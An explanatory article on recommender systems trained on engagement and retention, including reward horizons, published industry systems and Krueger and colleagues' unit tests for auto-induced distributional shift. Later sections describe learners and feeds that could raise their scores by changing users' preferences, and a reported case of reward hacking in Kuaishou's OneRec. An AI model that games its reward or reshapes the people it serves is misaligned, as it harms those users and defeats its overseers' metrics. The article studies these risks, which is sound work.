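# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems as AI trained on real-world outcomes

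## Judging an AI by its product or by its effect on people

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user. Recommenders produce the feed of a social network, the suggestions beside a video and the "you may also like" row in an online shop. Because a large platform can hold billions of items, the software usually works in stages. A fast model cuts the items down to thousands, and a slower one ranks those. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) describes recommenders as among the most widely deployed algorithmic systems, influencing what billions of people see, engage with and buy each day.

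Platforms record which recommended items people click and like, how long they watch, and whether they return. This behaviour is usually called engagement. Recommenders learn from it, and companies also use it to choose between versions of a recommender. A recommender is therefore evaluated by how people react to it, whereas a translation program can be evaluated by its translations.

Some AI tasks are *output-specified*, meaning that someone can judge success by inspecting what the system produced. For example, a bilingual lawyer can grade a program's English translation of a French contract by comparing it with the original, without knowing anything about the people who will use it. Other tasks are *outcome-specified*, meaning that success depends on something that happens after the system has finished its work. If a company grades a feed by whether the user returned the next day, nobody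 can determine the grade by reading the feed. Two identical feeds can get opposite grades when shown to different users, or to the same user in different weeks.

Whether an AI is judged by its product or by its effect on people depends on the grading method, not on the kind of product. A health agency could grade the translation of a leaflet by how many readers turned up for a vaccination, and an editor could grade a feed by reading through it for spam and duplicates. The grading method determines what can raise the score. A translation program graded by a lawyer who reads its output can raise its score only by producing text that is better, or at least looks better to her. A feed graded by return visits gains from anything that brings the user back, including a change in the user.

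### One user and three videos

Suppose a user named Mina opens a video app on Monday evening. The app can suggest one of three videos: a compilation of celebrity quarrels, a news bulletin, or the first lesson of a guitar course. The rule it uses to choose among them, based on what it knows about Mina, is its *policy*. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy the same way in mathematical form, as a function that takes the full history of what the system has shown a user and what she chose, and returns the next list of items.

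*Reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. As CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* explains, much of machine learning instead reduces an error rate, but in some settings the aim is to maximize the reward from a whole sequence of predictions. The operator decides what counts as reward, which in Mina's app is minutes watched. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that adjust a policy according to the reward its choices produce. The app makes suggestions to many people with histories like Mina's, records the minutes they watch, and shifts its policy toward the suggestions that led to more viewing, without anyone having to supply a correct answer for any particular evening.

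The averages below are made up, but they show why it matters how far ahead the counting goes.

| Monday's suggestion | Minutes on Monday | Minutes on Tuesday | Monday + 0.9 × Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity quarrels | 6 | 3 | 8.7 |
| News bulletin | 5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Guitar lesson | 4 | 8 | 11.2 |

A *myopic system* is trained only on the immediate reward of each choice. It suggests the quarrels because only Monday's minutes count. The *horizon* is how far into the future the rewards counted in training reach. With a horizon of two evenings, the system suggests the guitar lesson, because people who start the course tend to return for lesson two. The 0.9 is a discount factor, usually written γ, which makes later rewards count for somewhat less. In general, the total reward is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. If γ is zero, only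 r₀ counts and the system is myopic.

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, define an objective in this form for Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. The reward is 1 if the user returns or stays active within a set window after the recommendation and 0 if not, and the best policy is the one with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards. They treat this objective as an ideal because return visits are rare, come late, and are hard to attribute to a particular recommendation. The models that Pinterest deploys train on signals that arrive sooner, such as saves and downloads later in the same session. The formula also shows that a reward can have a time horizon built in. A system that counts only one reward per choice still optimizes for what happens over the next week if that reward is "returned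 within a week".

A longer horizon doesn't make the system's recommendations wiser. If the guitar course were replaced with the first episode of a conspiracy serial that produced the same minutes, the two-evening system would suggest the serial. In both cases, Tuesday's minutes are high because Monday's video changed what Mina wants to watch. The total doesn't measure whether she is glad of the change.

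To find out which policy does better in practice, the company runs an *A/B test*, a randomized comparison of two versions of a system on live users. It randomly assigns Mina to the two-evening policy and her neighbour to the myopic one. After some weeks, it compares the two groups on minutes watched, return visits and other metrics. Because the assignment was random, the company can attribute any difference larger than noise to the policy. But the test only compares one recommender with another, so an effect that both have on their users will not show up as a difference between the groups.

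### How real recommenders mix the two kinds of grading

Most rankers contain a model that predicts outcomes such as the probability that a given user will tap a given video. An engineer can check these predictions against a log of past sessions. If the model gave a 30 percent chance to each of ten thousand showings, the log should contain about three thousand taps. This part of the task looks output-specified. But the company keeps or drops the ranking built on these predictions according to its effect on people's behaviour.

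*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes optimization at YouTube on two levels. On the lower level, a ranking model learns from logs to maximize a reward that engineers construct from viewers' behavior within a session. The upper level is the choice of model architecture, training algorithm and reward definition, judged by "north star" metrics among live viewers. A model may get better at maximizing a badly chosen reward while viewers become less satisfied, and engineers could not detect this from offline numbers alone. The gains that decide between candidate changes are small. One new reward definition, written by an AI agent, raised an unnamed YouTube-wide metric by 0.05 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.08).

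Far more candidates are evaluated offline than are tested for their effect on live users. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports 1,586 completed offline evaluations over several months for two feeds in a gaming-community app at the Chinese company NetEase, compared with nine launch reviews that documented gains among live users. Engineers choose which candidates enter A/B tests. Human reviewers then weigh the offline evidence, the effects on users and the protected metrics before any version is released to everyone.

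Reports of successful launches show that companies ultimately judge a recommender by its effect on users. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that replacing LinkedIn's feed ranker increased time spent by 2.10 percent and likes, comments and shares by 3.52 percent compared with the previous production model. The effects were larger among daily users, and new members showed no statistically significant change. All of these numbers measure the behavior of LinkedIn's members, not the posts in the feed.

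Live testing at Pinterest revealed a fault that people probably could not have found by reading the feeds. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest added a penalty for images that users open and abandon within a second, reasoning that these were poor recommendations. The totals for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were falling among less frequent users, for whom half a second turned out to be a better cut-off. The team set separate thresholds for the two groups and ran the test again for a month, and the trends stayed positive in both.

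Even a score for click prediction can depend on a recommender's effect on people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender can raise its accuracy score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. The second method is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system's own behaviour alters its future inputs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has claimed that feeds do make their users more predictable. The paper treats this method as a form of cheating wherever the designers meant only the first, since the metric doesn't specify how the recommender should improve its accuracy. A recommender scored on a fixed log of past clicks can improve only by predicting better. But platforms keep collecting new logs from people who have been using the recommender,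 and it may already have changed their habits.

### What a user does, what she wants and what is good for her

On Monday Mina taps on the quarrels in her feed. If a friend asked, she would say she wants to learn the guitar. It might be best for her to put the phone down and sleep. Her behaviour, her preferences and her welfare are separate things, and the app logs only her behaviour.

Recommender systems constantly infer what people prefer from what they do. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) separates revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they happen to notice, from considered preferences, the choices they would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Those conditions are often not met. Many people deplore the angry tone of online debate but keep engaging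 with posts that provoke outrage. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models this formally by giving each user two utility functions, one for what she wishes to achieve and one that governs what she picks. If people are like that, a system that learns only from their picks cannot reliably optimize for their wishes, however much data it collects.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalized rankings gave shoppers substantially more consumer surplus than a plain bestseller list, though the gains were uneven. Consumer surplus is the value a buyer gets beyond the price, and economists normally infer it from what people choose. The finding is therefore good evidence that personalization helps people get what they choose, but weaker evidence that it serves their interests,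 since their choices may not track those interests.

Khosrowi and Beck observe that the standard justification for recommenders is that they make users better off by estimating their preferences and satisfying them. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories that later work in behavioural science and philosophy has contradicted. There is also no agreed measure of welfare to use instead. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that there is little consensus on how to define well-being. It treats long-term well-being as a major open problem for recommenders, one that would require measuring and optimizing over months or years. By comparison, Pinterest's home-feed experiments ran for three to four weeks.

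Industry writing tends to blur these distinctions. The Pinterest paper refers to "long-term user value" and the YouTube paper to "long-term user satisfaction", but the quantities used to measure them come mostly from behaviour, although YouTube's signals also include survey answers. A rise in return visits shows that people came back, but other evidence is needed to show whether they wanted to or whether it did them any good.

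People's preferences can also change, which may close the gap between what they do and what they want for the wrong reason. If six months of quarrels give Mina a real taste for them, her taps will match her stated wishes, and she will say in a survey that she is satisfied.

It is unclear whether rewarding a recommender system for outcomes teaches it to change people, and whether anyone could see this if it did. A system rewarded for return visits gets the same reward whether or not it obtains them by changing the user, but its learning algorithm may or may not discover that method. Carroll and colleagues note that the usual engagement metrics assign no value to a change in preferences, so a system could overwrite what a user wants and still appear to perform well as long as she stayed engaged. They added in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs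 in practice. Finding no sign of it in one system would not settle whether outcome rewards can teach systems to change people, because a system might fail to learn this even though its training could in principle have led it there. Krueger and colleagues list several possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training and chance.

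## How clicks, watch time and retention become a training signal

The outcomes used in training, and how long training waits for them, determine what a recommender can learn about changing its users. Platforms use outcomes in three ways. They train models on logs to predict what a user will do next. Some also use reinforcement learning to train the policy that chooses what to show. Their staff then compare versions on live users and often keep the one that brings more people back. Companies tend to describe all of this as optimizing for engagement, though predicting clicks doesn't require reinforcement learning and the time spans range from a few seconds to several months.

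### The route of one post to the screen

X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). Elon Musk, who owns X, had promised a new release every four weeks. The README file (X, 2026), which has an update dated May 15, describes the system in enough detail to follow a post through it.

Suppose Mina opens this feed. The system first gathers candidate posts from two places: a store called Thunder, which holds recent posts from the accounts she follows, and a component called Phoenix, which searches everyone else's posts. One neural network turns Mina's profile and her history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another network does the same for each post. Phoenix multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and retrieves the posts with the largest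 totals. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked.

The remaining candidates go to a ranking model, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind large language models) that X adapted from its Grok-1 model. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions. X wants some of these actions, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching a video or following the author. Others are complaints, made by tapping "not interested", muting, blocking or reporting. The model scores every post separately, so a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch.

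The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. It then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts Mina does not follow, and sorts the posts by score. Finally, it checks the top posts for spam, violence and deleted content before showing Mina the list.

Other large feeds work in a similar way but with more stages. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with about 400 million daily users, used a chain of retrieval, pre-ranking and ranking models that had to answer more than 400,000 requests a second, each within half a second. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the company set hundreds of goals for users, creators and the platform, which affected different stages of the chain and often conflicted.

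Some companies are now replacing parts of this chain with generative models. Kuaishou's replacement, OneRec, gives every video an ID made of three tokens, the units in which language models process text. It recommends a video by generating its ID one token at a time. YouTube engineers adapted a pre-trained language model to propose candidate videos. *PLUM* (2025) compares it with an embedding-based retrieval model that contributed to most of the impressions in production.

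### How one weight reverses two posts

A post's score is the weighted sum w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … , where each p is the predicted probability of an action and each w is a weight the company sets to reflect how much it values that action. Complaints get negative weights.

Suppose a guitar tutorial and a combative post about a celebrity quarrel both reach this step for Mina. The numbers below are invented.

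| Action | Weight | Probability for the guitar tutorial | Probability for the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Reply | 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Repost | 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "Not interested" | −4 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| **Score** | | **0.24** | **0.12** |

The tutorial scores 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.24 and the quarrel scores 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.04 − 0.12 = 0.12, so Mina sees the tutorial first. If staff decide that conversation is good for the platform and raise the weight on replies from 2 to 10, the tutorial rises to 0.32, but the quarrel rises to 0.60 and takes the top position. The quarrel overtakes the tutorial once the reply weight exceeds 4.4. This change requires no retraining, and the predictions of Mina's reactions stay the same.

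Real weights have been more lopsided than these. Twitter published an earlier version of its ranking code in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP, recounts what former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen found in one of the files. Taken at face value, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that drew a response from the post's author 75. If we apply the values for likes, retweets and replies to the two posts and leave out the complaints, the tutorial scores 0.40 and the quarrel 1.68.

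Such numbers go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* notes that platforms change their weights often, and that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it. It adds that predicted negative feedback had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want.

X's 2026 README gives the formula and the list of actions but not the weights, so an outsider can't work out whether X would rank the tutorial or the quarrel first. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubts that the partial release will bring clarity, since the Grok model's role in prioritizing posts remains uncertain.

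### Predicting the next action

Mina replies to the quarrel and scrolls past the next four posts. The platform records what it showed her and what she did, and uses these records as training examples. In the usual set-up, the label for "reply" is 1 for the post she answered and 0 for the other four. Training adjusts the model to reduce its prediction error. If the model gave an action probability p, the error for a single example is −ln(p) if the action happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. A model that gave Mina's reply a 6 percent chance has an error of 2.8 on that example. If she had scrolled past, the error would have been 0.06. The average error over many examples is smallest when the predicted probabilities match how often people act.

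OneRec's training pipeline processes about 18 billion examples a day, and Kuaishou keeps updating the deployed model from a live data stream to reflect changes in what people watch.

This level therefore optimizes how accurately the model predicts the next reaction, over seconds or minutes. The error does not depend on whether Mina comes back tomorrow. The examples are also a biased sample of her tastes, because the log contains reactions only to items the recommender showed. *OneRec Technical Report* describes this as a ceiling, since a model that only imitates the log learns from what the old system displayed and so struggles to do better than that system. Kuaishou gives this as its reason for adding reinforcement learning.

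The choice of label matters as much as the accuracy of the prediction. In its early years YouTube favored videos that attracted clicks, which helped videos with misleading titles and thumbnails, since a click counted the same whether the viewer stayed for ten minutes or five seconds. In 2012 the company switched to watch time. This removed much of that advantage but introduced a bias toward long videos, which can collect more minutes than short ones even if people like them less. Kuaishou's engineers were still correcting for that bias in 2025.

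### Pinterest's labels from later in the session

A platform can also train its model to predict behavior further into the future. Pinterest did this with the "downstream rewards" that Wang and colleagues published in July 2026. Its ranking model predicts both whether a user will save the image in front of her and what she will do after opening it.

The team began by looking for behaviour within a session that foreshadows a lasting return. They took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for those who then became active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. About 4 percent did. A statistical model trained on roughly a thousand features of a single day's activity could tell the two groups apart moderately well, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen returner above a randomly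 chosen non-returner, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Depth of activity mattered more than volume. Light engagement with many topics was a bad sign once the team controlled for how many images each person had seen, though it had looked like a good one without that control. Saves and long chains from one image to related images were good signs either way. In session logs, users who had just opened and saved an image on the home feed averaged 7.8 further feed views, compared with 4.45 for users who were simply on the home feed. Users also returned sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, by a median of about 2.2 hours.

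The paper acknowledges that these are correlations. People who already intend to use Pinterest more may both save more images and come back sooner. If so, pushing them to save more would do little to bring them back. The live tests are meant to check this.

The reward for deeper sessions is a discounted count of the saves, downloads and screenshots between the recommendation and the end of the session. Another reward is for engagement with images unlike any of the user's known interests, and a third signal penalizes images the user quickly abandons. In most cases the ranking model learns to predict each of these signals alongside the immediate actions, and its prediction becomes another term in the weighted sum. An automated search tunes the weights, and the team picks settings that improve retention while leaving immediate engagement roughly unchanged.

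The main results on the home feed are below, each relative to a version without the reward. A "successful session" contains at least one action such as a save, a search, a download or a click on an image.

| Added reward | Successful sessions | Total time spent | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% | Screenshots and downloads each +0.7% |
| Penalty for images abandoned at once | +0.16% | +0.35% | Unsuccessful sessions −0.40% |
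| Engagement with new interests | +0.1% | +0.15% | Weekly users with two or more kinds of use +0.18% |

Pinterest then extended the reward for deeper sessions to other parts of the app. The share of searches that led to a meaningful action rose by 0.25 percent. Adding the reward to notifications raised weekly active users by about 0.11 percent. The effects are small, but Wang and colleagues report that all are statistically significant, and the rewards are now in production in four parts of the app.

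The team contrasts this approach with reinforcement learning, which they consider hard to train and to move between parts of the app. The two approaches differ in their engineering, but less in the incentives they create. A ranker that predicts the engagement that will follow an image, and then favors images with high predictions, performs one step of what reinforcement learning does repeatedly. It estimates how much later reward each choice leads to under the current recommender and shifts toward the better choices. Retraining the model on the new logs is another such step. Pinterest's system therefore responds to effects beyond the next tap, but its deployed rewards mostly extend no further than the end of the session or the day.

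### Reinforcement learning on what happens later

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes an early large-scale example, a policy trained to choose among millions of YouTube videos. REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of a choice in proportion to the total reward that came after it, so a video that leads to a long evening of viewing gets credit for all of it. The YouTube system counted rewards over a period of hours.

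Its main technical problem was that most of the logged choices came from older recommenders. Suppose the old policy showed the guitar lesson to 1 percent of people like Mina and the new policy would show it to 2 percent. The log then contains half as many guitar lessons as the new policy would produce, so the correction counts each one twice. In general, the weight on a logged choice is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

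*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a Kuaishou system trained on a much longer-term outcome, how soon people reopened the app. Eight models predict reactions such as watch time, likes, follows and comments. Each time a user asks for more videos, a method called RLUR sets the weight on each prediction, from 0 to 4, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores. Staff raised the weight on replies by hand in the example with Mina's two posts, whereas RLUR adjusts the weights automatically for each request, according to what brings people back.

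RLUR tries to reduce the gap between sessions. If Mina closes the app at 10 p.m. and opens it at 8 a.m. the next day, the gap is ten hours. RLUR minimizes the sum T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …, where T₁ is the gap after the current session and T₂ is the gap after the next one. Kuaishou set γ to 0.95, so the fifteenth gap still counts about half as much as the first.

The discount applies only between sessions. If the team had also applied it at every request, then at the first of fifty requests in an evening, the user's return the next morning would have counted for only 8 percent of its value and had little effect on what the system learned.

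Return times are difficult to use as a reward because many things besides the recommendations affect them. People use the app differently at weekends, a news event can draw everyone back at once, and heavy users return quickly whatever they see. The team therefore divided each gap between visits by its predicted length, so that RLUR is rewarded when someone returns sooner than predicted for that user. They trained separate policies for heavy and light users. Because the reward arrives hours or days late, they also added immediate rewards for watch time and interactions.

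Cai and colleagues tested RLUR on live users against a standard search method that tries many weight settings and keeps the best. After about 100 days, people in the RLUR group opened the app 0.45 percent more often, daily active users were up 0.2 percent, and seven-day retention was up 0.063 percent. The researchers consider a 0.01 percent gain in retention statistically significant on a platform of this size. They state that the company had fully launched the system.

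The live test shows that RLUR worked as a whole, but not how much the long horizon contributed, because RLUR differed from its rival in several ways and also earned immediate rewards. The team tested the horizon more directly in a simulator fitted to Kuaishou's logs. Raising γ from 0 to 0.9 in a bare version of the method, so that it looked several sessions ahead, cut the average return time from 2.001 to 1.961 days. Adding the remaining techniques cut it to 1.892 days, a larger reduction than the longer horizon gave.

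### Reinforcement learning on a single video

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to look far ahead. OneRec uses it, but the reward covers one video at a time.

In the first version, the reward was a preference score predicted by a separate model for each pair of user and video. That model learned from people's clicks, likes, viewing and other reactions. For a sample of 1 percent of users, OneRec generated 512 candidate videos, the reward model scored them, and training made the candidates with above-average scores more likely. This was convenient because nobody had to watch the candidates, but it meant that OneRec learned from predicted reactions.

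*OneRec Technical Report* shows how the choice of reward can move two metrics in opposite directions. In one set of experiments, the team used only the predicted probability of viewing as the reward. With 128 candidates per request, OneRec without reinforcement learning increased the time people spent in the app by 1.11 percent over the old system, while the number of videos they viewed fell by 12.75 percent. Adding reinforcement learning raised the gain in time to 1.49 percent and deepened the fall in views to 15.06 percent. When the team switched to the broader preference score, adding reinforcement learning increased both time and views.

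The team also found "slight reward hacking", where the system raised its measured reward without a matching improvement in what the reward was meant to represent. One variant increased the predicted reward by 5.6 percent compared with an alternative, but increased time in the app by only 0.04 percent. The team attributed this to how the reward was defined.

For the next version, Kuaishou turned to what people did. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward based on how long someone plays a video, adjusted for the video's length. Suppose Mina plays 40 seconds of a one-minute video. The system looks up other videos of about that length in her history. If she played eight out of ten of them for 40 seconds or less, this video scores 0.8. Videos with scores in the top quarter of a training batch count as +1, videos marked "dislike" count as −1, and the system does not train on the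 rest.

Training OneRec on users' real behaviour instead of a reward model's guesses stops it from exploiting errors in the reward model. The team argues that this avoids reward hacking, but play time is still a stand-in for whatever Kuaishou wants from its users in the long run, and a system can increase it in ways that don't serve that goal.

The two rewards also produced different feeds. Compared with the first OneRec on the main Kuaishou app, the new architecture increased comments by 15.5 percent and time in the app by 0.27 percent when trained on the preference score, but comments by only 0.9 percent and time in the app by 0.30 percent when trained on play time. The team chose play time because it is the most plentiful signal and correlates closely with time in the app and with retention. They acknowledge that this is a rule connecting short-term behaviour to long-term results, and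 say that optimizing long-term value directly is a direction for future work.

### Choosing versions by retention

In its papers, Kuaishou consistently judges new versions by time spent in the app and by "LT7", a measure of how much people keep returning over seven days. *PIT* (2026) reports a 24-day test of a new way to represent videos and prioritizes these two metrics over all others.

Even very large tests usually find small differences. *PROMISE* (2026) reports a seven-day test with about 20 million users in each group, in which total time in the main app rose by 0.121 percent. *SWIM* (2026) describes a new component that picks the best of about 70 candidate lists. In a week-long test on 5 percent of traffic, the component increased time in the app by 0.351 percent and LT7 by 0.048 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 0.01 to 0.09). Kuaishou's users spend more than two hours a day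 in the app on average, so a gain of 0.351 percent is about 25 seconds per person per day. Across 400 million people, that would be roughly 2.8 million hours a day.

Retention is harder to increase than time spent. *ConAlign* (2026) calls retention metrics "notoriously difficult to improve at scale" and says most changes to the algorithm have a negligible or even negative effect on long-term engagement. It reports a gain of 0.029 percent in LT7 from a method meant to recover interests that biased training data had hidden. Gains may be easier in some markets. On Kwai, the company's app in Brazil, the team added separate components for watch time, sharing and new videos, and *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that 0.19 percent more users returned on the seventh day.

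Selection by A/B testing works on a longer time scale than most of the training beneath it. Each model may be trained only to predict a user's next reaction, but if staff test twenty such models and keep the one with the best retention, they are selecting for what users do the next week. In that respect A/B testing is an outer loop around training, much like meta-learning. It is far less efficient than training, since each test on millions of people yields only a handful of numbers and engineers have to come up with the candidate models. But it can select for retention even when the learning algorithm isn't designed to optimize it.

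The length of a test limits which effects it can select for. Most of these tests ran for a week. In Kuaishou's RLUR experiment, retention and daily users rose slowly for the first 80 days and then sharply between day 80 and day 100. A one-week test would have missed most of that effect, and it would miss a slow harmful effect just as easily.

A recommender can also look successful to staff who measure only time in the app, even when it harms the platform in other ways. When Kuaishou sent all the requests from a small test group to OneRec-V2, people spent 0.405 percent more time in the main app and commented 29 percent more. But views of newly uploaded videos, which have little history for a model to learn from, fell by 44.7 percent. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* treats this drop as a serious problem for the platform.

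### Which deployed systems learn from later outcomes

The systems that use reinforcement learning aren't always the ones that optimize for the long term, so it helps to sort systems by how far into the future their training signal extends.

| System | What training aims at | How far ahead the signal reaches |
|---|---|---|
| X, For You feed | Accurate predictions of fifteen actions | The reaction to one post |
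| OneRec, in *OneRec Technical Report* | A higher predicted preference score | One video |
| OneRec-V2, in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Longer play time relative to the user's habits | One video |
| Pinterest, in Wang and colleagues | Accurate predictions of immediate and later engagement | Mostly the rest of the session or day |
| YouTube's REINFORCE recommender | More total reward from viewing | Hours |
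| RLUR, in Cai and colleagues | Shorter gaps between visits | Many sessions, over days or weeks |

Of these, only RLUR directly trains a policy on whether people come back over many visits. The policy has limited control over the feed because it sets eight weights, while other models make the predictions. It can shift Mina's feed toward videos that provoke comments or toward videos she watches to the end, but it can't carry out a plan that depends on showing her one particular video before another.

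OneRec can choose individual videos, but it learns from each one separately. By mid-2025 it handled about a quarter of the requests in Kuaishou's main feeds, and *PIT* refers to OneRec-V2 as the company's production baseline in early 2026. Kuaishou has not published a system that combines OneRec's control over individual videos with RLUR's longer horizon, although its stated plans for OneRec suggest it is moving in that direction.

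X's position in the table is the least certain. Its ranking model predicts reactions to single posts, but X hasn't disclosed how it sets the weights on those predictions. Pinterest and Kuaishou tune their weights with retention in mind. If X's staff tune theirs using A/B tests that measure retention, the feed responds to long-term outcomes through the weights, even though the model does not.

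## When a learner scores better by changing its users

A click predictor can score better because its recommendations have changed its users, even if it is trained only on their next reaction. Krueger and colleagues investigated which training methods lead a model to exploit this effect, using test problems small enough to solve by hand.

### Two ways to change an audience

Suppose half of an app's users mostly watch celebrity quarrels, and the app predicts their next tap correctly 90 percent of the time. The other half have varied tastes, and the app predicts their next tap correctly 50 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 70 percent. Engineers could raise that figure by building a better model. But it would also rise to 90 percent if the users with varied tastes stopped using the app, or if showing them mostly quarrels made them as predictable as the first half. The model would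 be no better at predicting people with varied tastes in either case.

Both are examples of auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), since the model's own output has changed the data it receives next. When the users with varied tastes leave, the mix of users changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. Concept shift is a change in what each user wants, as when those users stay but their tastes narrow.

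Krueger and colleagues give a real-world mechanism for each. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderates. People who have seen a false story once tend to find it more credible afterwards (the illusory truth effect), so they are presumably more interested in similar stories. A platform can count the readers who leave, but it is harder to detect a change in what the remaining readers want, because the log records only their reactions to the stories the platform chose.

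ADS can also be a system's purpose. A collision warning that works well makes drivers brake, so the crashes it predicted don't happen. Nobody would call this cheating, because the designers wanted fewer crashes.

### Incentives that training does not find

In the paper's terms, an incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* to the learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

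In the app above, the model has an incentive to drive away people with varied tastes, because their departure would raise its accuracy. Training on one tap at a time may hide this incentive, since it never connects a recommendation with who uses the app later. A different training method might reveal it. Even then, the model might not drive people away, perhaps because it is too hard to predict which videos would do so, or because improving its predictions is an easier way to gain accuracy.

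Ordinary machine learning already relies on hidden incentives. A model would score better on the test set if it memorized the answers. Engineers leave that incentive in place but keep the test set out of training.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) uses causal diagrams to determine when there can be an incentive to control users' opinions. Its example is a system that selects content to maximize clicks over some period. The incentive can exist only if the content influences the user's opinions and the changed opinions influence the score. For instance, a more emotional user might be easier to predict and so produce more clicks. Designers can do little about the first influence, but they can remove the second by changing the objective. The diagram shows whether changing opinions could raise the score, but a particular learning algorithm may never discover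 how to do it.

This is a risk for engineers if a system behaves well only because an incentive happens to be hidden. Changing the training method could then make the system behave very differently, even if the metric stays the same. Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", a software engineering term for small checks of a single property, to see which methods keep such incentives hidden.

### The first unit test: two numbers to predict

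At each step the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, with no information about their values. The first has a variance of σ² in one state of the environment and is always zero in the other. The second has a variance of 1 in both states. The score is squared error, so the best prediction at any single step is zero for both numbers.

If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, its prediction also puts the environment in the calm state at the next step. The first number is zero in that state, so a prediction of zero is perfect.

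If the second number has mean zero and variance 1, the expected squared error of predicting p for it is 1 + p². Predicting 0.5 adds 0.25 to the error at this step but reduces the expected error on the first number from σ² to 0 at the next. If both steps count equally, this lowers the total error when σ² is greater than 0.25. If the next step is weighted by a fraction γ, γσ² must be greater than 0.25. With σ² = 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an average error of 2 per step, while one that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number averages about 1.25.

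A learner fails the test if it gives up accuracy now to make a later problem easier. Plain gradient descent passed. Each update changes p to reduce 1 + p², whose slope is 2p, so it moves p toward zero. The benefit of giving up accuracy comes one step later, as a lower error on a different number, and the current gradient has no term for that error.

The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best-scoring 20 percent and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The outer loop still scored learners by squared error, measured at the last step of each interval.

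Populations trained this way often failed. Some learners start with a prediction above 0.5 or drift there by chance. If σ² is 1, these learners finish an interval with an expected error of about 1.25, compared with 2 for the honest learners, so the outer loop copies them. Gradient descent keeps pulling their predictions back toward zero, but selection keeps bringing the high predictions back. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an extreme learner for the outer loop to copy, and with short intervals, because the outer loop then copies more often.

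### The second unit test: a game against one's past self

The second test puts a learner that chooses actions to earn reward in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the original game, each of two players does better by betraying the other ("defecting"), but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the test, the learner plays against its own previous choice, which it cannot see.

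| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last step** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last step** | +1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step, whatever it did last time, but lowers its reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. If reward at the next step counts for a fraction γ of reward now, cooperating is worthwhile when γ is greater than 1/2.

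The test checks whether training produced the myopic learner its designers asked for. It sets γ to zero, so a learner passes if it defects, even though defecting earns less in the long run. If cooperating stands for giving up a tap today to make a user more predictable tomorrow, a designer who chose myopic training to prevent this would want to know whether the training had failed.

YouTube adapted REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, for its recommender. REINFORCE passed the test when the researchers set γ to zero. When they added population-based training, large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate.

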